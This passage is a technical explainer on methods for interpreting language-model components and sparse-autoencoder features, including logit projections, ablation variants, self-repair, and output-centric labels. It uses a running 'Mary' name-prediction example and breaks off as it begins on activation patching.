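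Prediction neurons and suppression neurons tend to occur at different depths. In five GPT2-medium models trained from different random starting points, prediction neurons became increasingly common after about the halfway point, until suppression neurons suddenly became much more numerous in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same pattern in five models from another family, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A "Mary" component is therefore most likely to be a suppressor if it is in a late layer.

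SAE features in layer 8 of GPT-2 small fall into similar classes, although most have a roughly bell-shaped profile with a few outlying tokens that are often related in meaning. Checking a profile against a list of names can still produce a wrong label. For example, "promotes boys' names" describes only part of what feature 2896 in that layer does. The feature favours common boys' names over girls' names, but its most promoted tokens also include titles such as "Mr", and the tokens it lowers most are mainly female terms. It often fires on punctuation after "he" or "his".

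### Suppressors fire before the words they suppress

Some neurons lower the logits of a class of tokens, such as years. Gurnee and colleagues found that these suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token does belong to the class, which is the opposite of what one might expect. Their explanation is that the neurons fire when a token from the class is plausible but not certain.

A neuron can fire mostly before a word and still lower that word's probability if it corrects overconfidence. Suppose earlier layers give "Mary" a probability of 90% in contexts where the name actually follows 70% of the time. A neuron that fires in these contexts and lowers the logit of "Mary" by 1.35 brings the probability down to 70%, which improves the model's predictions on average. "Mary" is still the next word in 70% of the cases where the neuron fires, so a researcher who looked only at when it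 fires would see a strong association with the name and wrongly conclude that the neuron promotes it.

Gurnee and colleagues also found many prediction and suppression neurons for the same class of tokens. They suggest that the model combines several imperfect estimates of whether, say, a year comes next. In 12 models, Gerstner and Schütze compared the direction each neuron detects with the direction it writes. Neurons in early and middle layers tend to add more of what they detect, while those in later layers tend more towards removing it.

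Attention head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is the best-documented suppressor. It attends to an earlier word that the model is about to repeat and lowers that word's logit. McDougall and colleagues established much of this from the head's weights. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated what the head would write if it attended to that token alone. In 84.7% of cases, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. On ordinary web text, when the head attended strongly to a word, that word was among the ten most suppressed 78% of the time.

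McDougall and colleagues used a similar test to find what the head attends to. They set the residual stream equal to the unembedding direction of one token, as if the model were predicting only that token, and calculated which earlier token the head would attend to most. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, it was the token being predicted. Simple matching between similar vectors doesn't explain this, even though GPT-2 uses one matrix both to encode input tokens and to score output tokens, because the result changed considerably when they replaced the predicted token's direction with the encoding of a token the model had read.

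The projection check works well for this head because most of its effect on the model's predictions goes directly to the logits. McDougall and colleagues kept only the part of its output that lowers the logit of each word it attends to, and this preserved 81.1% of the head's effect. In the IOI task, the head suppresses "Mary" because the name movers have already promoted the name, so it lowers the right answer's logit most when the model gives that answer the highest probability.

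### Names the model has just read

A positive projection can mislead as well. Because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to encode and score tokens, a feature that only records that the current token is "Mary" is likely to point along the unembedding direction for "Mary". Feature 18206 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small may be an example. Its direction favours girls' names, including many that are not on the list of common ones. But it often fires on girls' names, and especially strongly on the second piece of a name that the model splits in two, such as the "ole" in "Carole". It could well help the model put the pieces of a name together without helping it predict the next name.

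Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately. They took the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most according to the logit lens, a set they call $\ell$. They also took up to 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active and collected the token with the highest activation in each, which gives a set $T$. The input score is the share of these tokens that the logit lens also lists:

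$$S_{in} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the feature's activation by ten times the highest activation of any feature at that point. They then found the token in $\ell$ that the model now ranked highest. If its rank is $r$, its probability is $p$ and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, the score is

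$$S_{out} = P_{raised} - P_{normal}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

Any token with a substantial probability ranks near the top, so in practice $S_{out}$ is roughly the probability the model gives to the most likely of the 20 tokens when the feature is raised.

In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and features between these two regions had low scores on both measures. Feature 9508 in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, and its top tokens are all forms of "primary". When Arad and colleagues strongly amplified this feature, the model mostly repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Feature 8827 in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its top tokens are forms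 of "hair". Amplifying it by a suitable amount made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

Output scores also helped to pick features for steering, which means raising a feature to influence what the model writes. The 20 tokens appeared in a short generated text an average of 0.5 to 0.6 times across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 times for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Selecting the same number of features at random brought no improvement. Selecting only by late layer gave an average of about 0.8, so the score does more than identify late features.

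On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, Arad and colleagues found that selecting features raised the score for SAEs from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. They also report scores two to three times as high as the benchmark's original SAE results, but part of that improvement came from something other than selection, since their runs without selection also beat the original results.

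A few features score high on both measures, and these often promote words that follow their top tokens. One feature whose top token is "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. A similar feature for "Mary" might promote a common surname. To find out whether the feature in the running example records the name or anticipates it, a researcher can compare its activation on "Mary" with its activation on the token before. The output score needs caution here because it measures the effect of a very large push, and the feature may rarely be that active in normal use.

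### Labels that include the output

Most automatic labels, including those from the methods Paulo and colleagues used, are based only on the texts that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared these labels with labels based on two other kinds of evidence. The first was the 50 tokens the feature most promotes and the 50 it most suppresses, according to its projection onto the vocabulary. The second was the tokens whose logits changed most when the researchers amplified the feature on 32 random pieces of text. In each case, a language model wrote the label from the evidence.

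The researchers tested the descriptions in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description and five that should not. The description passed if the average activation was higher on the first five. It failed if the feature did not fire on any of the ten, so scores can fall well below 50%. For the output test, the researchers generated three sets of texts, one with the feature amplified and two with random other features amplified. A judge model then picked the set that best matched the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

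The table shows the percentage of SAE feature descriptions that passed in Gemma 2 2B. "Neuron layers" refers to SAEs trained on the output of the layers that contain the neurons.

| Source of the description | Residual stream, input test | Residual stream, output test | Neuron layers, input test | Neuron layers, output test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activating texts | 56.6 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 35.1 |
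| Projection onto the vocabulary | 50.1 | 56.5 | 20.9 | 37.2 |
| Logit changes after amplification | 44.7 | 54.9 | 22.3 | 40.3 |
| All three together | 66.6 | 64.9 | 55.7 | 48.7 |

For the neuron layers, descriptions based on activating texts did barely better than chance at identifying what a feature makes the model write. The projection did only slightly better, so a list of promoted tokens does not guarantee a good output description. Combining the sources helped on both tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say that the output-based methods beat activating texts on the output test across all models, but in their results for residual stream features in Llama 3.1 8B, the projection scored 64.2%, below the 71.8% for activating texts. Amplification scored 72.0%.

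They also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%. For another 23%, the projection gave a more general version of the same concept, and for the remaining 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature fires on text about business competition and promotes "war", as in "trade war" or "bidding war". The figures probably overstate the agreement, because the sample included only descriptions that passed both tests.

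The projection can even help researchers find inputs that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features in Gemma 2 2B that a public database listed as never active and wrote prompts from the features' output descriptions and top tokens. The prompts activated 62% of the residual stream features and 9% of those from the neuron layers. Many of the successful prompts were just a start marker and one token.

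### When later layers erase the direction

Direct logit attribution gives a component credit for everything it writes, as if it all stayed in the residual stream until the end. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a head whose output mostly does not. They studied GELU-4L, a model with only four layers, and measured how much of a component's output $b$ was present in a later vector $v$ with the projection ratio

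$$PR(v, b) = \frac{v \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means it is gone. For head 0.2, the ratio stayed near 1 until layer 2, where six of the eight heads wrote in roughly the opposite direction. Together, these six removed about 91% of head 0.2's output in the median case. To check that they were reacting to head 0.2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the information those heads copy. The ratio after layer 2's attention heads was then 0.91, compared with 0.12 in a normal run.

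The attribution still adds up correctly, because the negative credit for the six erasing heads offsets the positive credit for head 0.2. But looking at head 0.2 alone overstates its net effect. Across random text samples, the contributions of head 0.2 and the erasing heads had a correlation of -0.70, and on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of what head 0.2 appeared to contribute.

Janiak and colleagues then looked for prompts on which this would mislead a researcher. They picked four tokens, including "bottom", whose unembedding directions happen to align with the head's output, and wrote a prompt for each. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model gives "bottom" a higher probability than "top", and direct logit attribution gives head 0.2 part of the credit. When they replaced the head's input with activations from 300 unrelated texts, its credit stayed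 the same, so its contribution to "bottom" did not depend on the prompt. The same replacement had a large effect on the credit given to the other top-scoring heads.

A name feature could receive false credit in the same way if its direction favoured "Mary" over "John". Prompts on which "John" is the right answer would expose this, because a constant push towards "Mary" would lower the feature's score on them as much as it raises the score on the others. Janiak and colleagues therefore recommend varying the right answer, and also checking the attribution with activation patching. Their evidence comes from one head in a very small model, so it is unclear how common the problem is. The problem should matter less for a feature in one of the last layers, since few components come after it.

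### Effects that pass through later layers

The projection check also misses a feature's effects on later components, such as the S-inhibition heads' effect on the name movers. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that influence later components in a similar way. One in layer 4 of GPT2-medium makes a head in layer 5 attend more to the marker at the start of the text, where there is little to copy, so the head writes less. The neuron's own projection would not show this effect.

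Early layers are the hardest to read, because many more components follow and can transform what a feature writes. The most promoted tokens are often word fragments with no common theme. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens as a remedy. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines for each layer $\ell$ the matrix

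$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{final,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The term in brackets describes how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ alters the final vector at the same or a later position $t'$. The average is over positions and 1,000 prompts. The score of a direction $d$ for a token is then $u \cdot J_\ell d$, instead of the $u \cdot d$ used in the ordinary check. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses this score to rank the tokens that a single direction promotes.

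The averaging is a drawback for questions about the next word because it includes later positions. A high score for "Mary" may mean that the model is likely to write the name several words later. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) adds that the average matrix need not behave like any of the matrices being averaged. For example, a feature that raised "Mary" in half of all contexts and lowered it equally in the other half would score zero. The method also does not make the earliest layers readable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, reports that the most informative range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the model.

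Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, follow a feature through the later layers on a particular input, without averaging over prompts. Each later block leaves the existing stream in place and adds its own response. If a feature writes the vector $v$ and two blocks follow, with responses to small changes given by the matrices $J_1$ and $J_2$, then $v$ reaches the end as

$$(I + J_2)(I + J_1)\,v = v + J_1 v + J_2 v + J_2 J_1 v$$

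The logit lens keeps only the first term, the direct effect. The second and third terms are each block's response to the feature itself, and the fourth is the second block's response to the first block's output. Query Lens multiplies the whole sum by the unembedding matrix and lists the 25 tokens with the highest scores. A second version works backwards from the encoder vector to the input to find the tokens that would most increase the feature's activation.

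To test the output version, Lee and colleagues artificially raised each feature on 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that" and recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking. The output score is the share of these 25 tokens that the method had listed. For the input score, they took the tokens with the strongest activations and calculated the share that the method had listed. The table compares each version's score, in percent, with that of the corresponding form of the logit lens.

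| Model | Output, logit lens | Output, Query Lens | Input, logit lens | Input, Query Lens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 12.6 | 15.2 | 7.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 6.1 | 10.6 | 0.7 | 21.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8 | 9.3 | 1.7 | 14.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 8.3 | 9.4 | 1.9 | 21.7 |

The improvement is large for inputs but modest for outputs. In GPT-2 small, Query Lens correctly lists about four of the 25 tokens, compared with about three for the logit lens, and in the two largest models the confidence intervals overlap. This may be partly because the method calculates the effect of a very small change, while the test makes a larger one. The advantage over the logit lens is also greatest for features far from the end of the model, so Query Lens would probably add little for a "Mary" feature in one of the last layers.

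Query Lens can still make a feature readable when the logit lens fails. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the logit lens lists unrelated fragments in several languages for a feature in layer 13 of Gemma 3 1B, while Query Lens lists first names, including Nicky, Rhonda, Pablo, Martha and Sarah. The feature appears to promote names through later layers, although its own direction doesn't point towards any of them. Because the list includes both men's and women's names, this feature would also be easy to miss if a researcher measured only the difference between "Mary" and "John".

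## Evidence from removing a component

Some features promote names only through later layers, so their own directions don't point towards any name. Removing such a feature reveals its influence because the removal can change what every later layer computes. In this method, called ablation, researchers run the model on a prompt, run it again without the component's contribution, and compare the outputs. They have to choose what to put in place of the missing contribution.

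### What counts as absent

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a set of reference texts, and resample ablation substitutes its output on another text chosen at random. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds optimal ablation, which substitutes a constant chosen to hurt the model's performance as little as possible.

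Suppose a name mover writes 3 units of a signal that some name comes next and 2 units of a signal for "Mary", and the reference texts are IOI prompts with 100 different right answers. These numbers are invented.

| Output of the head | Some name | "Mary" | "Susan" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | 3 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Resample ablation, from a "Susan" prompt | 3 | 0 | 2 |

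All three methods remove the head's preference for "Mary" over "John". Only zero ablation also removes the signal that a name comes next, so it can lower the probability of "Mary" for two reasons. Resample ablation introduces a wrong name, which makes individual results noisy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues therefore drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts in *The Hydra Effect* (2023).

Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation over zero ablation for the IOI circuit because zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, and zero ablation gave noisy results. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero-ablating everything outside a circuit required keeping more components in it to maintain performance.

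Mean ablation removes only what varies across the reference texts. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would still encode that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues avoided this by averaging over prompts with the same templates but three unrelated names. They also averaged within each template, so the word at a given position always had the same grammatical role.

Zero ablation is less artificial for an SAE feature, because the feature is off on most text anyway. Mean ablation can be riskier. Suppose the feature that fires before "Mary" really responds to "gave a drink to". Its activation is then much the same on every IOI prompt, so replacing it with its average over those prompts changes almost nothing. The researcher would see no effect even if the feature raises the logit of every name.

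A small hobby experiment on Gemma 2 2B shows how much the result can depend on the ablation method. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 and found a feature that fires when a word occurs for the second time. On 2,000 artificial sequences, zero-ablating one attention head in that layer cut the feature's activation by 57%, while mean-ablating the same head raised it by 7%. Mean-ablating any other head in the layer changed it by no more than about 14%.

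The experiment covered one model, one layer and one SAE size, and did not include resample ablation. The qualitative result held in two retrained SAEs, but the percentages come from a single run and describe a feature's activation rather than the model's predictions. Mean ablation may also have given the wrong answer, because the averages came from the same artificial sequences, all of which repeat a word, and so may have preserved part of the signal that the feature detects.

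### Removing a direction or a single feature

Researchers can also remove a direction from the residual stream without choosing a component. If $h$ is the residual stream vector and $d$ is a direction of length 1, directional ablation replaces $h$ with

$$h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

The new vector has no component along $d$, whichever parts of the model contributed to that component. The formula requires $d$ to have length 1. If its length were 2, the formula would subtract four times the correct amount. Later layers can also write along $d$ again, so the projection must be repeated after each of them to keep the direction out.

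Removing one SAE feature is a narrower change. If feature $j$ has activation $f_j$ and direction $d_j$, setting $f_j$ to zero and keeping everything else changes $h$ to $h - f_j d_j$. The result still includes the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$, the part of $h$ that the SAE fails to rebuild.

Suppose the "Mary" feature has an activation of 4 and a direction of length 1. Features for other women's names point partly the same way, and together they bring the total along that direction to 6. Subtracting the feature leaves 2, while directional ablation leaves 0 and so removes part of the other name features. When the "Mary" feature is off, subtraction changes nothing, but directional ablation still removes whatever other components added along the direction. A large effect from directional ablation is therefore evidence about the direction, and only indirectly about the feature.

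Zero isn't necessarily a neutral value along a direction either. If $h \cdot d$ is usually about 5, setting it to 0 is a bigger disturbance than mean ablation along $d$, which would set it to about 5.

The effect of the SAE's reconstruction error can be larger than the effect of one feature. Suppose the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3.5 in the intact model, 2.9 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and 2.7 when the reconstruction also lacks the "Mary" feature. Removing the feature lowers the difference by 0.2. Comparing 2.7 with 3.5 would give 0.8, but 0.6 of that comes from the reconstruction error. Researchers avoid this mistake either by adding the error $\varepsilon$ back after removing the feature or by comparing two reconstructions that differ only in that feature.

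### What a convincing drop looks like

If a feature predicts "Mary", removing it should lower the logit of "Mary" on prompts where that name comes next. The removal should change little else and have a larger effect than removing other features that are about equally active on the same prompts. Suppose removing the feature lowers the logit of "Mary" by 1.2 when "Mary" is the correct next word, and lowers the logit of "John" by 1.1 when "John" is correct. The feature then matters for names in general, so the label "predicts Mary" is too narrow.

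In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) applied similar requirements to a different hypothesis, that language models have features that detect grammatical errors and make the sentences containing them less probable. They used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differ in one word and have almost the same meaning. The pairs covered 13 grammatical phenomena.

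For each SAE feature, they subtracted its average activation on the grammatical sentences from its average on the ungrammatical ones. The features with the highest scores were the candidate error detectors. The researchers then ran each sentence through the model with the SAE in place, first with all features intact, then with the candidates set to zero, and finally with an equal number of random features set to zero. They required three results:

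1. Removing the candidates makes ungrammatical sentences more probable, and by more than removing random features does.
2. Grammatical sentences barely change. Their average log-probability moves by less than 0.05, and the change does not differ significantly from the one that random features produce.
3. The effect favours ungrammatical sentences over grammatical ones, again by more than with random features.

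The study covered six models, from GPT-2 small to a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters, which gives 78 combinations of model and phenomenon. By the stricter of two counts, the first criterion held in 59 combinations, the second in 12 and the third in 15. All three held in only one combination, which involved GPT-2.

Subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 shows the usual way removal experiments mislead. Removing the 15 candidate features from layer 10 raised the log-probability of sentences with agreement errors by 0.263, but it also raised the log-probability of correct sentences by 0.229. The features therefore mostly affected the probability the model assigned to any sentence of this kind. Without the comparison to correct sentences, they would have looked like error detectors, because removing random features lowered the log-probability of sentences with errors by 0.021. Removing only the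 top candidate did not isolate an effect on errors either.

The third criterion seems too strict, because Hardy and Padó calculate it so that the ungrammatical sentences must end up more probable on average than the grammatical ones. Subject-verb agreement fails it for this reason, although the removal raised the probability of the ungrammatical sentences slightly more than that of the grammatical ones. The second criterion is better evidence against the hypothesis, but features that detect errors might still exist in a form that the score or the SAEs missed.

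Their random features are also a fairly weak control, because these features were not matched to the candidates for how often or how strongly they fire. Removing a feature that is off on a prompt has no effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* uses a stronger control, with random sets matched for both frequency and strength. On a task where Gemma 2 2B has to match words to labels, removing nine selected features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine matched random features left it at 93.6% on average over 20 trials.

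### When removal changes nothing

Removing the name movers from GPT-2 small barely affects performance on the IOI task because the backup heads compensate, so a researcher using ablation alone might conclude that the name movers do nothing. Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 became robust to missing parts because it was trained with dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random.

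McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and removed one layer's output at a time. For each removal, they compared the direct effect, which is the change in the answer's logit if every other component keeps its original output, with the total effect, which is the change when later components' outputs can change too.

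In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. After the researchers removed an attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the answer than before, a response they named the Hydra effect. Late neuron layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

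Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens and several families of models. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the total change in the right token's logit and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

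Part of this effect comes from the rescaling step before the unembedding, and no component has to take over anything. Removing a head usually makes the final vector shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges all the remaining contributions. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

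where $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the removal. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes the scaling factor 2% smaller, so that $S/S'$ is about 1.02. The first term is $+0.30$ and the second is $-0.51$, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The distortion is smaller for a logit difference. With a difference of 3.56, as in the IOI task, and the same contribution from the head, the first term is only 0.07 and the difference falls by 0.44.

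Rushing and Nanda found that rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. Rescaling also depends on the ablation method. On the 2% of tokens where one head in a 160-million-parameter model contributed most, the scaling factor shrank every time under zero ablation, 98.75% of the time under mean ablation and 90.66% of the time under resample ablation. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the scaling factor fixed.

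Another part of the repair occurs because removing a component also removes later components' existing opposition to it, as Ahmad and colleagues argue for the IOI circuit. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. The head's direct effect is 1, but removing it also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda traced much of the repair in the last neuron layer to a few neurons like this on any given prompt, although the neurons differed between prompts. For one head they examined, no neuron ranked among the ten with the largest repair effect on more than 16% of tokens.

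Some of this opposition seems to be routine. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, including Llama and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the layer before it wrote. The next layer cancels some directions almost completely and strengthens others. Removing a feature whose direction the next layer cancels would have little effect, because the feature contributes little to the output. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so it probably wouldn't explain a null result for the feature in the running example.

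Removing a feature can therefore leave the output unchanged for two reasons. Under erasure, a later component cancels what the feature writes, so the output never depended on it. With a backup, the feature does affect the output in the intact model, but another component takes over after the removal. McGrath and colleagues distinguished the two by comparing what each later component wrote before and after the removal. An erasing component writes against the name in the intact run and stops when the feature is gone, while a backup starts promoting the name only after the removal.

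Researchers can also remove a component's suspected backups before testing it. If either of two circuits is enough to produce the right name, removing one changes nothing until the other is gone. Wang and colleagues tested the heads in their circuit this way, usually removing other heads of the same type first. Every head then had a measurable effect, though for some it was only about 1% of the original logit difference. To test an SAE feature this way, researchers would also remove other features for "Mary" or for women's names, and would remove matched random groups of features as a control.

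Self-repair usually compensates for only part of a component's removal, so even a partial drop is informative. Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is therefore less of a problem for finding the most important components than for measuring how much each one contributes. It is most likely to mislead researchers about a component with a modest effect, such as a single feature among many that favour the same name.

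### When a large drop supports the wrong label

A large drop can also mislead, most simply because removing a feature can damage the model's predictions in general. If the feature carries information about sentence structure, removing it may make "Mary" less likely along with every other sensible continuation. Researchers should be able to catch this by checking whether other words drop too, and whether removing matched random features has a similar effect.

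Neither check is enough when the model relies on a cue that only correlates with the right answer. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on activations from Pythia-70M, a very small model, and Gemma 2 2B to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. They chose training data in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the answer perfectly.

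The researchers then identified the SAE features that most affected the classifiers' answers, 67 in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. Some of these features track gender. Removing one of them would make the classifier worse at recognising nurses in the training data, so a researcher who tested it on that data could easily mistake it for a nursing feature.

Marks and colleagues instead read the texts on which each feature fired and the words it promoted. They judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to profession, mostly because those features concerned gender, and set them to zero. They tested the classifiers on biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "matches gender" is the percentage of answers that agree with the person's gender, so 50% means the classifier doesn't rely on gender. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy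 for any combination of gender and profession.

| Model and treatment | Profession correct | Matches gender | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Pythia, random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 |
| Pythia, irrelevant features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Pythia, removed and retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Gemma, original | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
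| Gemma, random features removed | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemma, irrelevant features removed | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| Gemma, removed and retrained | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |

The features influenced the classifiers, and removing them helped because they carried the wrong information. After removing the features, the researchers retrained the final classifier on the original, unbalanced biographies. The retrained classifiers did about as well as ones trained on balanced data, which scored 93.0% and 95.0%. In Gemma, removing the features without retraining raised profession accuracy only to 76.0%, so the removal probably also disrupted some useful information.

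The random control provides limited evidence, since features picked at random from a large dictionary will mostly be inactive on these biographies. The stronger evidence is that reliance on gender fell almost to chance while accuracy on profession rose, which general damage wouldn't produce. Seeing this required the balanced biographies, because gender and profession always agree in the training biographies and no ablation could have separated them there.

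### Whether the effect is the same every time

An average drop can hide large differences between prompts. In July 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* introduced Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, which removes the same feature on many prompts and compares the resulting changes across the whole vocabulary. For feature $j$ on prompt $c$, the change is

$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi\big(D(z - z_j e_j)\big) - \phi\big(D(z)\big)$$

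Here $z$ is the list of feature activations on that prompt, and $z - z_j e_j$ is the same list with feature $j$ set to zero. $D$ rebuilds the activation from the list, and $\phi$ runs the rest of the model and returns the logits. Both terms use the SAE's reconstruction, so the reconstruction error doesn't count as part of the feature's effect. A positive number for "Mary" means that removing the feature raised the name's logit, so the feature had been suppressing it.

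The next step divides each change by its length, which leaves only a direction $v$, and averages the similarity between all pairs of the $n$ prompts:

$$C_j = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

A score of 1 means that removing the feature always changes the logits in the same proportions. The researchers count a feature as having one consistent effect if it scores at least 0.80 and a single axis accounts for at least 80% of the variation. They check the remaining features for other simple patterns, such as effects that vary within a few dimensions.

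They studied Gemma 2 2B at layer 12 with three kinds of SAE, each with about 65,000 features. Four of their five tasks depend on instructions or examples in the prompt:

- copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the same sequence
- giving the label that the prompt assigns to certain words
- completing a rule about invented categories, such as "every storpist is a stopin"
- translating a word, after a few examples

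The fifth task asks for the country in which a city lies, which the model has to know from training.

Features that help with the fifth task are "value-like" because they are tied to fixed information, such as France. To find them, the researchers searched for a small set of features that could change a city's country without changing its other attributes. "Pointer-like" features support an operation whose result depends on the prompt. These were chosen because they were active on at least 90% of a task's examples, whatever the answer. The researchers count translation as a mixed case because it also draws on vocabulary the model has learned.

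In all 12 combinations of task and SAE, removing all of a task's pointer-like features at once lowered accuracy more than removing matched random features did. The drop ranged from 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. But individual features rarely had consistent effects. The table sums the results across the three SAEs and leaves out value-like features with too few usable prompts.

| Effect on the logits | Pointer-like features | Value-like features |
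| --- | --- | --- |
| One consistent direction | 3 (1.3%) | 25 (0.2%) |
| Other low-dimensional pattern | 3 (1.3%) | 2,032 (19.1%) |
| Opposite or several directions | 0 | 26 (0.2%) |
| Diffuse | 74 (31.0%) | 2,589 (24.4%) |
| No defined pattern | 159 (66.5%) | 5,960 (56.1%) |
| Total | 239 | 10,632 |

Removing a value-like feature has a structured effect more often than removing a pointer-like one, but the structure usually spans several directions. It is no more likely to have one consistent effect. For example, removing a feature for France might favour another country in one prompt and a different language in the next.

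The percentages depend on thresholds the researchers chose, and more than half of the features fit none of the categories. The results also come from one model and one layer near its middle. A feature close to the output has fewer layers after it, so its effect might well be more consistent. Choosing features active on 90% of examples may also have included some that respond to the prompt's format and have little to do with the operation.

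The analysis suggests that a feature involved in predicting names can have a precise role and still get a low consistency score. Suppose a feature helps the model copy whichever name is in the prompt, and removing it lowers only that name's logit, always by 1. Two prompts then have a similarity of 1 if they contain the same name and 0 otherwise. With ten equally common names, the consistency score is only about 0.1, even though the feature helps equally on every prompt.

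The feature might also raise all names a little. If this shared part is at right angles to the part for the specific name and $b$ times as long, the similarity between prompts with different names is

$$\frac{b^2}{1 + b^2}$$

The score would reach 0.80 only if the shared part were twice as long as the specific part. A high score would therefore suggest that the feature promotes names in general, or one particular name, rather than mainly copying.

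An SAE feature always writes along the same direction, so it can't itself write "Mary" on one prompt and "John" on another. A copying feature would also have to work through later components, for example by making attention heads copy the name they find in the text. The projection check would miss this effect, and measuring the logit of "Mary" on every prompt could miss it too. Suppose removing the feature lowers the correct name's logit by 1, and ten names are each correct equally often. The average drop for "Mary" would be 0.1, which is easy to dismiss as noise. Measuring the logit of the correct name on each prompt would show the full drop of 1.

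A diffuse effect doesn't by itself show copying, since removing an irrelevant feature could also disturb different words on different prompts. The researchers suggest that pointer-like effects vary because the right answer varies, but they did not test whether the largest changes fall on the right answer. If a feature copies names, removing it should weaken the prediction of the right name more than that of other names in the same prompt, and the affected name should change when the researcher changes the names in the text.

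## Evidence from swapping activations between two prompts

In activation patching, researchers run the model on two versions of a prompt with different names, copy a component's activation from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. The copied activation is a realistic replacement because the model produced it while processing an actual prompt. If a feature represents "Mary", copying its activation into a run where the answer is "John" should make the model more likely to predict "Mary".

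### Copying one activation

One suitable pair consists of the usual IOI prompt, whose answer is "Mary", and the same text with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end, whose answer is "John". Researchers call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted. They run the model three times:

1. They run it on the clean prompt and save the activations.
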